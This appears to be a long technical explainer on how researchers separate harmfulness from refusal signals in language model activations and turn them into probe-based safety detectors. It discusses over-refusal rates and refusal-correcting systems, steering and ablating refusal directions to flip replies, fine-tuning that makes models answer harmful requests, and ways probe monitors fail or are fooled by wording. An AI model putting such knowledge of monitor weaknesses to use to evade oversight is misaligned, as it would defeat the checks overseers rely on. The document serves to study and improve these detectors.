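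Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the template tokens. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from where they steered. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

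A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a harmfulness direction. But in a version of the Llama experiment that compared this direction with random ones of equal length, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama models.

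Harmfulness also seems to have several directions. Zhao and colleagues computed separate ones for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction from the same prompts averaged 0.89 with the other categories' refusal directions. On harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction changed every reply to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of replies to "No", and subtracting an average across all categories changed 52%. A harmfulness detector built from one kind of harm may therefore miss others.

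### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score across all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the average is above zero. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the cluster averages. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

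The table shows the percentage of requests that each classified correctly as harmful or harmless, with Llama Guard 3 first and Latent Guard second.

| Model answering the requests | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.4 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 / 78.5 | 37.3 / 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.0 / 91.6 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons. On three types of adversarial prompt, it did better in six of nine, tied in one and did worse in two. A detector that followed refusal would get nearly everything in this table wrong, so Latent Guard is detecting something closer to harmfulness.

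However, it caught only 59.3% of harmful-but-answered requests for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. This also qualifies the clustering result, because a group's average score can fall on the harmful side even when many of its members' scores don't. The model may often answer a harmful request because its activations don't clearly mark the request as harmful.

The comparison also somewhat favored Latent Guard, because the test prompts came from XSTest and SorryBench, and the examples used to compute its cluster averages included other prompts from both datasets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, the Qwen2 version correctly classified 80.1% of safe prompts and 34.0% of unsafe ones, compared with 92.6% and 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version flagged most prompts of both kinds, so it correctly classified 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but only 35.3% of the safe ones.

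Zhao and colleagues blame the narrow set of examples. On another dataset, OpenAI's moderation test set, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After they added a small number of harmful examples from that dataset (50, for instance), it caught 83% to 95%. These figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't show whether adding examples also made the detector flag more harmless texts.

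Further training can change whether a model refuses without much changing its harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer such requests, but their harmfulness scores at the last request token hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag the requests. The researchers tested only this narrow kind of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for more extensive training or for training aimed at the harmfulness representation itself.

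### Evidence from newer and larger models

Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not generalise beyond models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Several groups tested other models in 2026, and most found at least a partial separation between harmfulness and refusal.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separable harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers, becoming nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The refusal directions selected in the searches described earlier came from layers 10 and 11 of the same model, so the layers that work best for steering refusal may be among the worst for a detector that needs to distinguish refusal from harmfulness.

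The low cosine similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token position. The labels don't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, so the low similarity shows that the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts differs at the two positions, but it doesn't show what either position represents.

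Chua and colleagues' analysis of replies controls for harmfulness better. They computed a second refusal direction by comparing refusals of harmful prompts with harmful replies to harmful prompts, so the requests were harmful in both groups. At layer 27, this direction aligned with the refusal direction from the end of the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness directions. But they obtained the harmful replies by ablating the prompt's refusal direction, which could have produced some of that alignment.

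Reblitz-Richardson's work on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B shows that the measured similarity between harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on how they are constructed. A harmfulness direction at the last request token separated harmful from harmless requests by 5.01 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC above 0.999 if both groups were normally distributed. Its cosine with the refusal direction from a later position was only 0.16. But when Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the last request token, from overlapping contrast sets, their cosine was 0.977. This high cosine is weak evidence about the model, because similar groups of prompts at the same position will produce similar directions.

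Even if harmfulness and refusal are separate, harmfulness should influence refusal. To measure how much, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged activations between matched harmful and harmless requests in OLMo-3-7B. Exchanging only the part along the harmfulness direction reproduced about a third of the full exchange's effect on the refusal score. Exchanging the part along 16 directions for general moral content reproduced about a quarter, although these directions accounted for two thirds of the effect on the model's moral judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal and the moral directions 85%. OLMo-3 refuses only about 17% of even the most severe requests in this experiment, so its results concern an internal score more than actual refusals.

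*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives a more direct figure for a small model. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts, and the harmfulness score predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. So harmfulness helps to predict refusal among harmful prompts, but leaves a lot unexplained.

Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English, so other languages provide natural examples of harmful prompts that models answer. In a multilingual model that handles English and several Indian languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a harmfulness signal that was present across languages and strongest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. However, the harmfulness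 signal was weak even at its peak, where it separated harmful and harmless prompts by only 0.95 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) similarly argues that models represent the harm in these languages but fail to act on it.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that in multi-turn conversations, directions from the request tokens separated harmful from harmless cases better than directions from the template tokens in most settings. It describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct", which fairly describes the 2026 results as a whole. This distinction has held in larger models, but it varies with the layer, the model and how researchers build the directions.

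### Harm and refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Almost all of this evidence comes from open-weight models. An exception is Anthropic's preliminary experiment on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *Circuits Updates*). The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When each question followed a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions), about what guessing would give.

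The model chose a wrong answer instead of refusing in words. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the information was present but often didn't appear in the output.

Goel and colleagues traced the failure to attention. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at the earlier one. Normally, a query feature for "an answer is needed" matches a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the right letter forward. After a statement of harmful intent, harm-detection features on the key side also interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which lowered the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, and the heads often attended to the wrong option.

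The refusal feature is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the harm-detection features on the correct option didn't reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening them on the wrong option raised it to 81%, but required steering earlier and at more layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers before the result reaches the refusal feature.

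This evidence is useful because harm detection and refusal appear as different features in a production model, and the experiment shows one way they interact. But 129 questions about picking a letter are very different from the requests models ordinarily refuse. Goel and colleagues also didn't test whether either set of features works well as a detector on harmful requests the model answers or harmless ones it refuses.

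### What each detector should output

A refusal detector and a harmfulness detector make different predictions about the four combinations from the start of the report.

| Request and reply | Refusal detector | Harmfulness detector |
|---|---|---|
| False article about a president's heroin addiction, refused | Yes | Yes |
| Fake five-star reviews, written | No | Yes |
| How to kill a Python process, refused | Yes | No |
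| Health benefits of yoga, listed | No | No |

A refusal detector can score well overall even if it detects only whether a request is harmful. Suppose a test set has 450 refused harmful prompts, 450 answered harmless ones, 50 answered harmful ones and 50 refused harmless ones. A perfect harmfulness detector, used to detect refusal, would be right on the first 900 prompts and wrong on the other 100. Its accuracy and recall would both be 90%, with a false positive rate of 10%.

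A better test is to calculate the AUROC separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Within each group, a refusal detector should score the prompts that the model refuses above those that it answers. A detector that responded only to whether a request is harmful would get about 0.5 in both groups. One that responded to how harmful the request is could still score above 0.5, because models tend to refuse the worst requests most often. Matching the refused and answered prompts for severity therefore makes the test stricter.

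Running both detectors on the same request could be more useful than running either alone. If only the harmfulness detector fires, the model may be about to comply with something it should decline, and if only the refusal detector fires, it may be about to over-refuse. Refusal rates don't show whether the two signals disagree. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a fall in refusals could mean either that a model no longer recognises harm or that it recognises harm and doesn't act on it, and that these problems need different remedies. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with a probe, but the attempt failed and they withdrew the result.

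Refusals for lack of knowledge provide another useful test. Kazei's questions about recent events involve no harm, so a harmfulness detector should flag none of them, however often the model refuses. If a supposed refusal detector also fails to flag the questions the model refuses, it may be detecting harmfulness, or only the kind of refusal in its contrast set.

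## How is a direction turned into a detector, and how far can its score be trusted?

A direction needs a threshold to work as a detector, and the simplest threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. In the two-number example, the refused prompts average about 3.13 along the refusal direction and the answered ones about 0.89, so the threshold is 2.01. A new prompt with the activation (2.5, 0.5) scores 0.894 × 2.5 + 0.447 × 0.5 = 2.46, which is above the threshold, so the detector predicts a refusal.

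### Where to put the threshold

A halfway threshold assigns each new activation to the group whose average is closer. This is sensible if refusals and answers are equally common, both groups are equally spread out, and a missed refusal is as bad as a false alarm, but those conditions often fail. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) used a difference in means to detect violations of written rules and found that the two groups' scores were not equally spread. They set their threshold on a separate set of labelled examples.

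A handful of prompts isn't enough to set the threshold precisely. In the two-number example, the two refused prompts score 4.02 and 2.24, and the two answered prompts score 1.34 and 0.45. Any threshold between 1.34 and 2.24 classifies all four correctly, but a new prompt that scores 1.8 would be classified as refused with a threshold of 1.5 and as answered with a threshold of 2.01.

If false alarms and missed attacks don't matter equally, the researcher can weight them differently when choosing the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed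 attacks.

A detector can rank cases well and still classify them poorly if its threshold is badly set. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a larger version of the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen on their rule-violation dataset. It ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its built-in threshold, meant for other kinds of harm, flagged few violations, so its F1 was only 0.16 out of 1. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 to 0.77 without changing the scores.

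### Combining the scores of many tokens

A refusal detector that scores only the last end-of-prompt token produces one score per request. A harmfulness detector may have to score every token of a long document, which requires a rule for pooling, or combining, the scores.

Suppose a prompt has six tokens that score 0, 0, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the threshold is still 2.01. The table shows the pooled score under four rules, first for this prompt and then after the user adds 94 tokens that all score 0.

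| Pooling rule | How it works | 6 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the scores | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Attention-weighted | Average the scores with weights that the probe has learned to compute from the activations (here 4 for the two high-scoring tokens and 1 for the rest) | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Moving average | At each token, add half its score to half the previous value, then take the highest value | 3 | 3 |
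| Maximum | Take the highest score | 4 | 4 |

The mean misses the prompt at both lengths. Attention weighting catches the short version but misses the long one, because every extra token takes a small share of the weight. The added text doesn't affect the other two rules. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines two of these ideas by computing an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeping the highest.

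Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since each token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold and the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 10% of harmless 1,000-token prompts. One of the Gemini probes that used a maximum caught every attack hidden in a long document but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The same problem arises when a monitor scores one task several times, as it might for an agent that takes many steps. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that with a false positive rate of 5% per step, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states whether it applies to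 a token, a request or a whole task.

The order of pooling and scoring can also matter. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, pool the activations before applying a linear probe, whereas Kramár and colleagues score each token and then pool the scores. Both orders give the same result when pooling takes the mean, but generally not when it takes the maximum, because the highest value of each number in the activation may come from a different token.

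### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A detector can have two thresholds instead of one. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a request passes if the probe scores it below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if it scores above the upper one. A larger language model judges the requests in between. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so if 8% of requests go to the larger model, the cascade costs roughly 8% as much as sending every request to that model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

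The larger model can't correct the probe's confident mistakes because it doesn't receive those inputs. If 5% of attacks score below the lower threshold, the cascade can catch at most 95% of attacks, however good the larger model is.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, use two thresholds to correct a model's refusals. Their system, RISA, scores each prompt with fixed rules if one applies and otherwise with a probe on the final layer. The probe's training labels say whether the model *should* refuse, so it is closer to a harmfulness detector than to a detector of coming refusals. RISA then compares the score with what the model did:

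- If the score is above the upper threshold and the model answered, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal.
- If the score is below the lower threshold and the model refused, RISA asks the model to try again.
- Otherwise it leaves the reply alone. It also does this when no rule applies and the activation is unusually far from the probe's training data.

RISA sets its upper threshold so that at most about 5% of harmless calibration prompts score above it, and its lower threshold so that at most about 5% of harmful ones score below it. The lower and upper thresholds were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B. Each model needs its own thresholds because, for a prompt that scores 0.65, RISA would overrule an answer from Qwen but leave one from Llama unchanged.

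RISA's scores are meant to be probabilities. Chang and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the probe's raw output into a number between 0 and 1. This probability depends on how common harmful prompts were in the data used to fit the curve, which had 100 harmful prompts and 75 harmless ones. The odds of harm in that data were therefore 4 to 3 before seeing the score. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, which are 1.75 times as high. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to less than 0.2%.

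### Measuring how well a detector works

AUROC measures how well the scores rank refused prompts above answered ones. Suppose we add a third refused prompt, with a score of 1.0, to the two-number example. Pairing each of the three refused prompts with each of the two answered prompts gives six pairs. The refused prompt scores higher in five of them, and the exception is the new prompt paired with the answered prompt that scored 1.34. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

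The AUROC is 0.83 regardless of the threshold. At a threshold of 2.01, the detector catches two of the three refusals and raises no false alarms. At 0.9, it catches all three but also flags one of the two answered prompts.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 100% at the first threshold and 75% at the second. Lowering a threshold never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this area has no fixed value for guessing. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) explains that a random score gets an area equal to the share of positives in the data. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing if half the examples are positive, but very good if 1% are.

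Recall at a fixed false positive rate is often the most useful figure for someone running a detector. For example, if the operator can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, recall at that rate is the share of positives the detector will catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim report this figure alongside AUROC.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many refusals when its false positive rate is kept low. In one of Gao's tests, a detector used activations from before Llama-3.2-3B wrote anything to predict whether it would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.934. Gao then used separate data to set cautious thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate below 5% or 10%. On the test requests, the stricter threshold caught 72% of refusals with a false positive rate of 1.8%, and the looser one caught 78% with a rate of 8.7%. The stricter threshold was more cautious than necessary, but a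 less cautious version of it still caught only 75% of refusals.

A detector with a higher AUROC can be worse at the chosen threshold. In a follow-up, Gao trained the detector to rank well only where the false positive rate is at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the looser threshold it caught more refusals (81%) with fewer false alarms (6.7%). This isn't a proven way to train detectors, because Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% level cut recall from 72% to 57%.

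### When positives are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 90 of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The detector classifies 99.0% of the requests correctly, but one that never flags anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, would be 94.5% here. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on screening for early cancer, warns that this measure can also make a system look more useful than it is.

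The same detector has very different precision depending on how common positives are:

| Share of positives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |

Researchers often test refusal detectors on equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in the first row, but the share of positives in deployment may be closer to that in the last row. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes a similar effect for tools that predict violent crime. It estimates that with an AUROC of 0.70, precision falls from about 70% to about 10% as the share of positives falls from 50% to 3%.

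Precision in the last row could be improved by a much lower false positive rate or by a second stage of review. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.09%. Alternatively, a larger model could review the 1,089 flagged requests. If it confirms 95% of the real positives and clears 95% of the false alarms, about 86 correct flags and 50 wrong ones remain, and precision rises to 63%. This assumes that the larger model is as accurate on the flagged requests as on others, which may not be true, because it could misjudge the same harmless requests as the probe.

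### Two detectors with high AUROCs

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small 2026 study by Xu at Dartmouth College, shows how rare positives affect a real detector. Xu tried to distinguish adversarial harmful prompts that Llama-3.2-1B had answered (the positives) from ones it had refused. The detector takes the average activation over the first eight tokens of the reply. Its score is the difference between that activation's distance to the nearest refused training examples and its distance to the nearest answered ones.

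The AUROC was 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.587. That is still far better than guessing, which would have given about 0.058 because the test set had 14 answered prompts and 226 refused ones. The accuracy and F1 that Xu reports imply that the detector correctly flagged 13 answered prompts, missed one and wrongly flagged 27 refused ones, so only about a third of its flags were right.

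Xu attributes the weaker result to the answered prompts, whose activations were widely scattered. The test set's imbalance also explains much of it. With the same recall (93%) and false positive rate (12%) on a balanced test set, 89% of the flags would have been correct.

RISA shows that a detector can rank prompts well and still produce false positives. On 800 test prompts, its probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in all three models. But at a threshold of 0.70, they flagged 7% to 10% of the harmless prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they resembled harmful ones.

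The complete system made the models refuse far more harmful prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate on one set of harmful questions rose from 50% to 94%, but the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions also rose, from 4% to 14%. The probe was only partly responsible for this second increase, since the rate was 9% with either the rules or the probe alone.

Chang and colleagues also built versions of RISA that read other layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probes at layers 14, 21 and 28 all had an AUROC of 0.991, but over-refusal on XSTest was 9%, 9% and 14%. The test used only 100 harmless XSTest questions, so the gap is five questions and may be partly luck. But over-refusal also depends on the thresholds and the model's first replies, so it can differ between probes with the same AUROC.

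Correctly detecting a mistaken refusal may not fix the reply. Qwen3-4B initially refused 107 of 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and RISA correctly triggered a retry on 84 of them. The model's over-refusal rate fell only from 55% to 46%, because it often refused again.

### Keeping the data separate

A researcher makes several choices while building a detector, and each one can end up fitted to chance patterns in the data. Testing on the same data would then give a score that is too high. The usual remedy is to use different prompts for each choice and keep a final set for a single test.

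| Purpose | Sadhu and colleagues | RISA |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the direction or probe | 40% of the examples | 1,188 prompts |
| Choose the layer | 20% | None, because the layer was fixed in advance |
| Set the threshold | 20% | 350 prompts, half of them for converting scores to probabilities |
| Final test | 20% | 800 prompts |

Related prompts should stay in the same part of the data. If "How do I kill a Python process?" is in the training data and "How can I kill a Python process?" is in the test data, the detector can score well on the second question because it was effectively trained on it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, keeps each true statement together with its false counterpart because the two share a topic.

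Published splits don't always keep training and test data separate. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in the refusal dataset also appeared in its training data. Removing them changed the results only slightly. On the remaining 762 requests, the AUROC was 0.942 and recall was 71% and 77% at the two thresholds.

### Choosing the best of 160 candidates

Choosing the candidate with the highest score inflates that score even if every candidate is equally good. Suppose a researcher tests 160 candidates, one for each combination of 32 layers and 5 tokens, on the same 64 validation prompts, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64), or 5 percentage points, so some candidates will score above 80% by luck and others below it.

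The highest of 160 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.7 standard errors above the mean. The winning candidate will therefore typically score 92% or 93%, but it will fall back to 80% on new prompts. This drop occurs because chance raised the first score, which was selected as the highest of 160, and doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong with the direction.

Real candidates aren't independent. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so candidates from neighbouring layers misclassify many of the same examples. If the 160 candidates behaved like 10 independent ones, the expected excess would be about 1.5 standard errors, and the winner would score about 88%.

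*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to do better than the model's output, but did worse once the researchers chose the layer on validation data.

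Choosing among trained probes by their test error also makes a method look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and reported its error on separate test data. The lowest test error among the 100 probes was often much lower than the error they reported.

### Comparing the score with chance

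An AUROC of 0.5 is the right baseline for a score fixed in advance. If researchers search over layers and pick the one that scores best, chance alone can produce a much higher AUROC. They can estimate how much higher in several ways.

One check is to try random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this without any selection, and the random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of six models on the task of telling test prompts from ordinary use. Sadhu and colleagues instead put 200 random directions through the same search as their real one, and the AUROC for detecting rule violations came to 0.71. The real direction scored far higher, at 0.952, but a score of 0.72 would have been barely better than random.

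The size of the inflation depends on the task. On two other tasks, random directions scored 0.50 to 0.65 with selection and 0.49 to 0.51 without it. More data doesn't always remove the inflation. On one of these tasks, random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of examples. A likely reason is that a random direction is rarely exactly perpendicular to the difference between the groups, so it does separate them slightly, and the search picks the layer where it separates them best.

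Comparing against random directions accounts for the search but not for fitting the direction. To account for both, the researcher can shuffle the labels, as in the earlier check on the difference in means, and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shuffled the labels 1,000 times for a probe of whether a model is familiar with a person or thing. The AUROC at the best layer averaged about 0.65 across shuffles, and in 5% of them it exceeded 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A single shuffle, which gave values of 0.62 to 0.64, isn't enough to reveal this range and would make a real result of 0.70 look better than it is.

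Repeated shuffles also give a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 200 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. A lower p-value requires more shuffles, however strong the real result is.

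A detector that only recognises topics can also get a low p-value, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to topic as well as to refusal.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, address a related worry, that a flexible probe may have memorised its answers. In their original version, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. If the probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

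To test a refusal probe, a researcher could give each topic a random label, so that all questions about yoga might count as "refused" and all questions about tax as "answered". Unlike fully shuffled labels, these labels carry over to new prompts about the same topics, so a high score on held-out prompts would show that the probe can succeed by learning topics.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the idea to small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. It trains control probes with the same capacity as the real ones, but replaces all of each sequence's labels with those of another sequence. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes had an accuracy of 49.8% to 50.2% and the real probes at least 99.97%, so memorisation can explain little of the real probes' accuracy.

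### How many test prompts are enough?

The 3/n rule of thumb used earlier for labelling errors also applies to false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, since a detector with that rate would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of raising none. At a 1% rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless requests.

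Gao uses the same calculation to decide whether there is enough data to set a threshold at all. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below a limit α, the researcher needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless examples, rounded up.

| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of harmless examples, the threshold must be the highest score among them, which may be so high that the detector misses most positives. More examples allow a lower threshold. Gao had 372 for the refusal detector and could use the twelfth-highest score while keeping the false-positive limit at 5%.

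Another of Gao's tests predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. It had only 23 independent negative examples for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure set no threshold. The detector had an AUROC of 0.874, but it raised no false alarms only because it never fired.

The guarantee holds only if later requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Gao tested a monitor for agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. A threshold set for a false alarm rate of at most 10% produced 14 false alarms in 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, the probability of a rate that high would have been less than 0.2%.

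Recall is calculated only from positives, so it needs its own sample of them. Xu's detector caught 13 of 14 positives (93%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to nearly 100%. If it had caught 90 of 100, the interval would be about 82% to 95%.

Positive examples can be hard to find, as with over-refusals. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to train probes with very few of them, using spam and dishonest answers as test cases. With 1 to 10 positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each, and it raised the AUROC of their five best kinds of probe by about 0.05. Having GPT-4o-mini write new positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But writing ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

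These methods help with training, but they don't add real positives to the test set. Generated examples are a poor substitute in a test because they may resemble each other more than real cases do. Repeated samples have a similar problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated 25 replies per prompt, but 25 replies to one prompt provide much less information about new prompts than one reply to each of 25 prompts. The sample size for a confidence interval is usually the number of separate requests, not the number of tokens or replies scored.

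## Does the detector read meaning or the wording of the prompts?

A detector can have a high AUROC, a low p-value and plenty of test prompts, and still respond only to the wording of the datasets used to build it. Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, written for different purposes. AdvBench consists mostly of one-sentence commands to do something harmful, while Alpaca has everyday instructions and Natural Questions has queries that people typed into Google. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore also differ in vocabulary, sentence form, length and punctuation. Held-out prompts from the same collections share these differences, so testing on them can't show that a detector relies on wording.

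### What a classifier can do without a model

A researcher can measure how much the wording reveals by training a classifier on the text alone. Naive Bayes, for example, compares how common each word is in the harmful and harmless prompts and multiplies the ratios. Suppose "hack" is 40 times as common in the harmful prompts, "recipe" is 20 times as common in the harmless ones, and all other words are equally common in both. For "Is there a hack for this pancake recipe?", the classifier calculates odds of 40 to 20, or 2 to 1, that the question is harmful. The classifier is wrong here, but it would still do well on most datasets because few of their harmless prompts contain "hack".

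A classifier can sometimes score well on a detection test without access to the words. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails or web pages an agent reads. The standard test compares moments just after the agent has read such instructions with other moments in the same conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so the test barely distinguished them from a classifier that had no access to the words.

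When a text-only baseline scores well, the dataset is too easy, but the probe doesn't necessarily use the same cues. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used pairs of story sets that share their premise, characters and genre but express opposite ends of a concept. A word-frequency classifier separated the two ends with a median AUROC of 0.986 across 1,036 concepts. But in most of the ten cases tested, masking the most distinctive words left the concept's direction largely unchanged. To find out which cues a probe uses, researchers need prompts whose wording suggests one answer and whose meaning suggests another.

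### Wang and colleagues' case against probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly detect phrasing and trigger words. They used chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The training prompts came from one harmful and one harmless collection, and the probe classified held-out prompts from the same collections with over 98% accuracy.

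The probes were much less accurate on harmful prompts from collections not used in training. After training on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, they classified at most 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, and in some cases almost none. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, an unseen set of harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. On familiar data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. The probes' near-perfect scores on that data were therefore weak evidence that they detected harm.

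Next, they had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the harmful content with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This suggests that the original phrasing had caused many of the false alarms.

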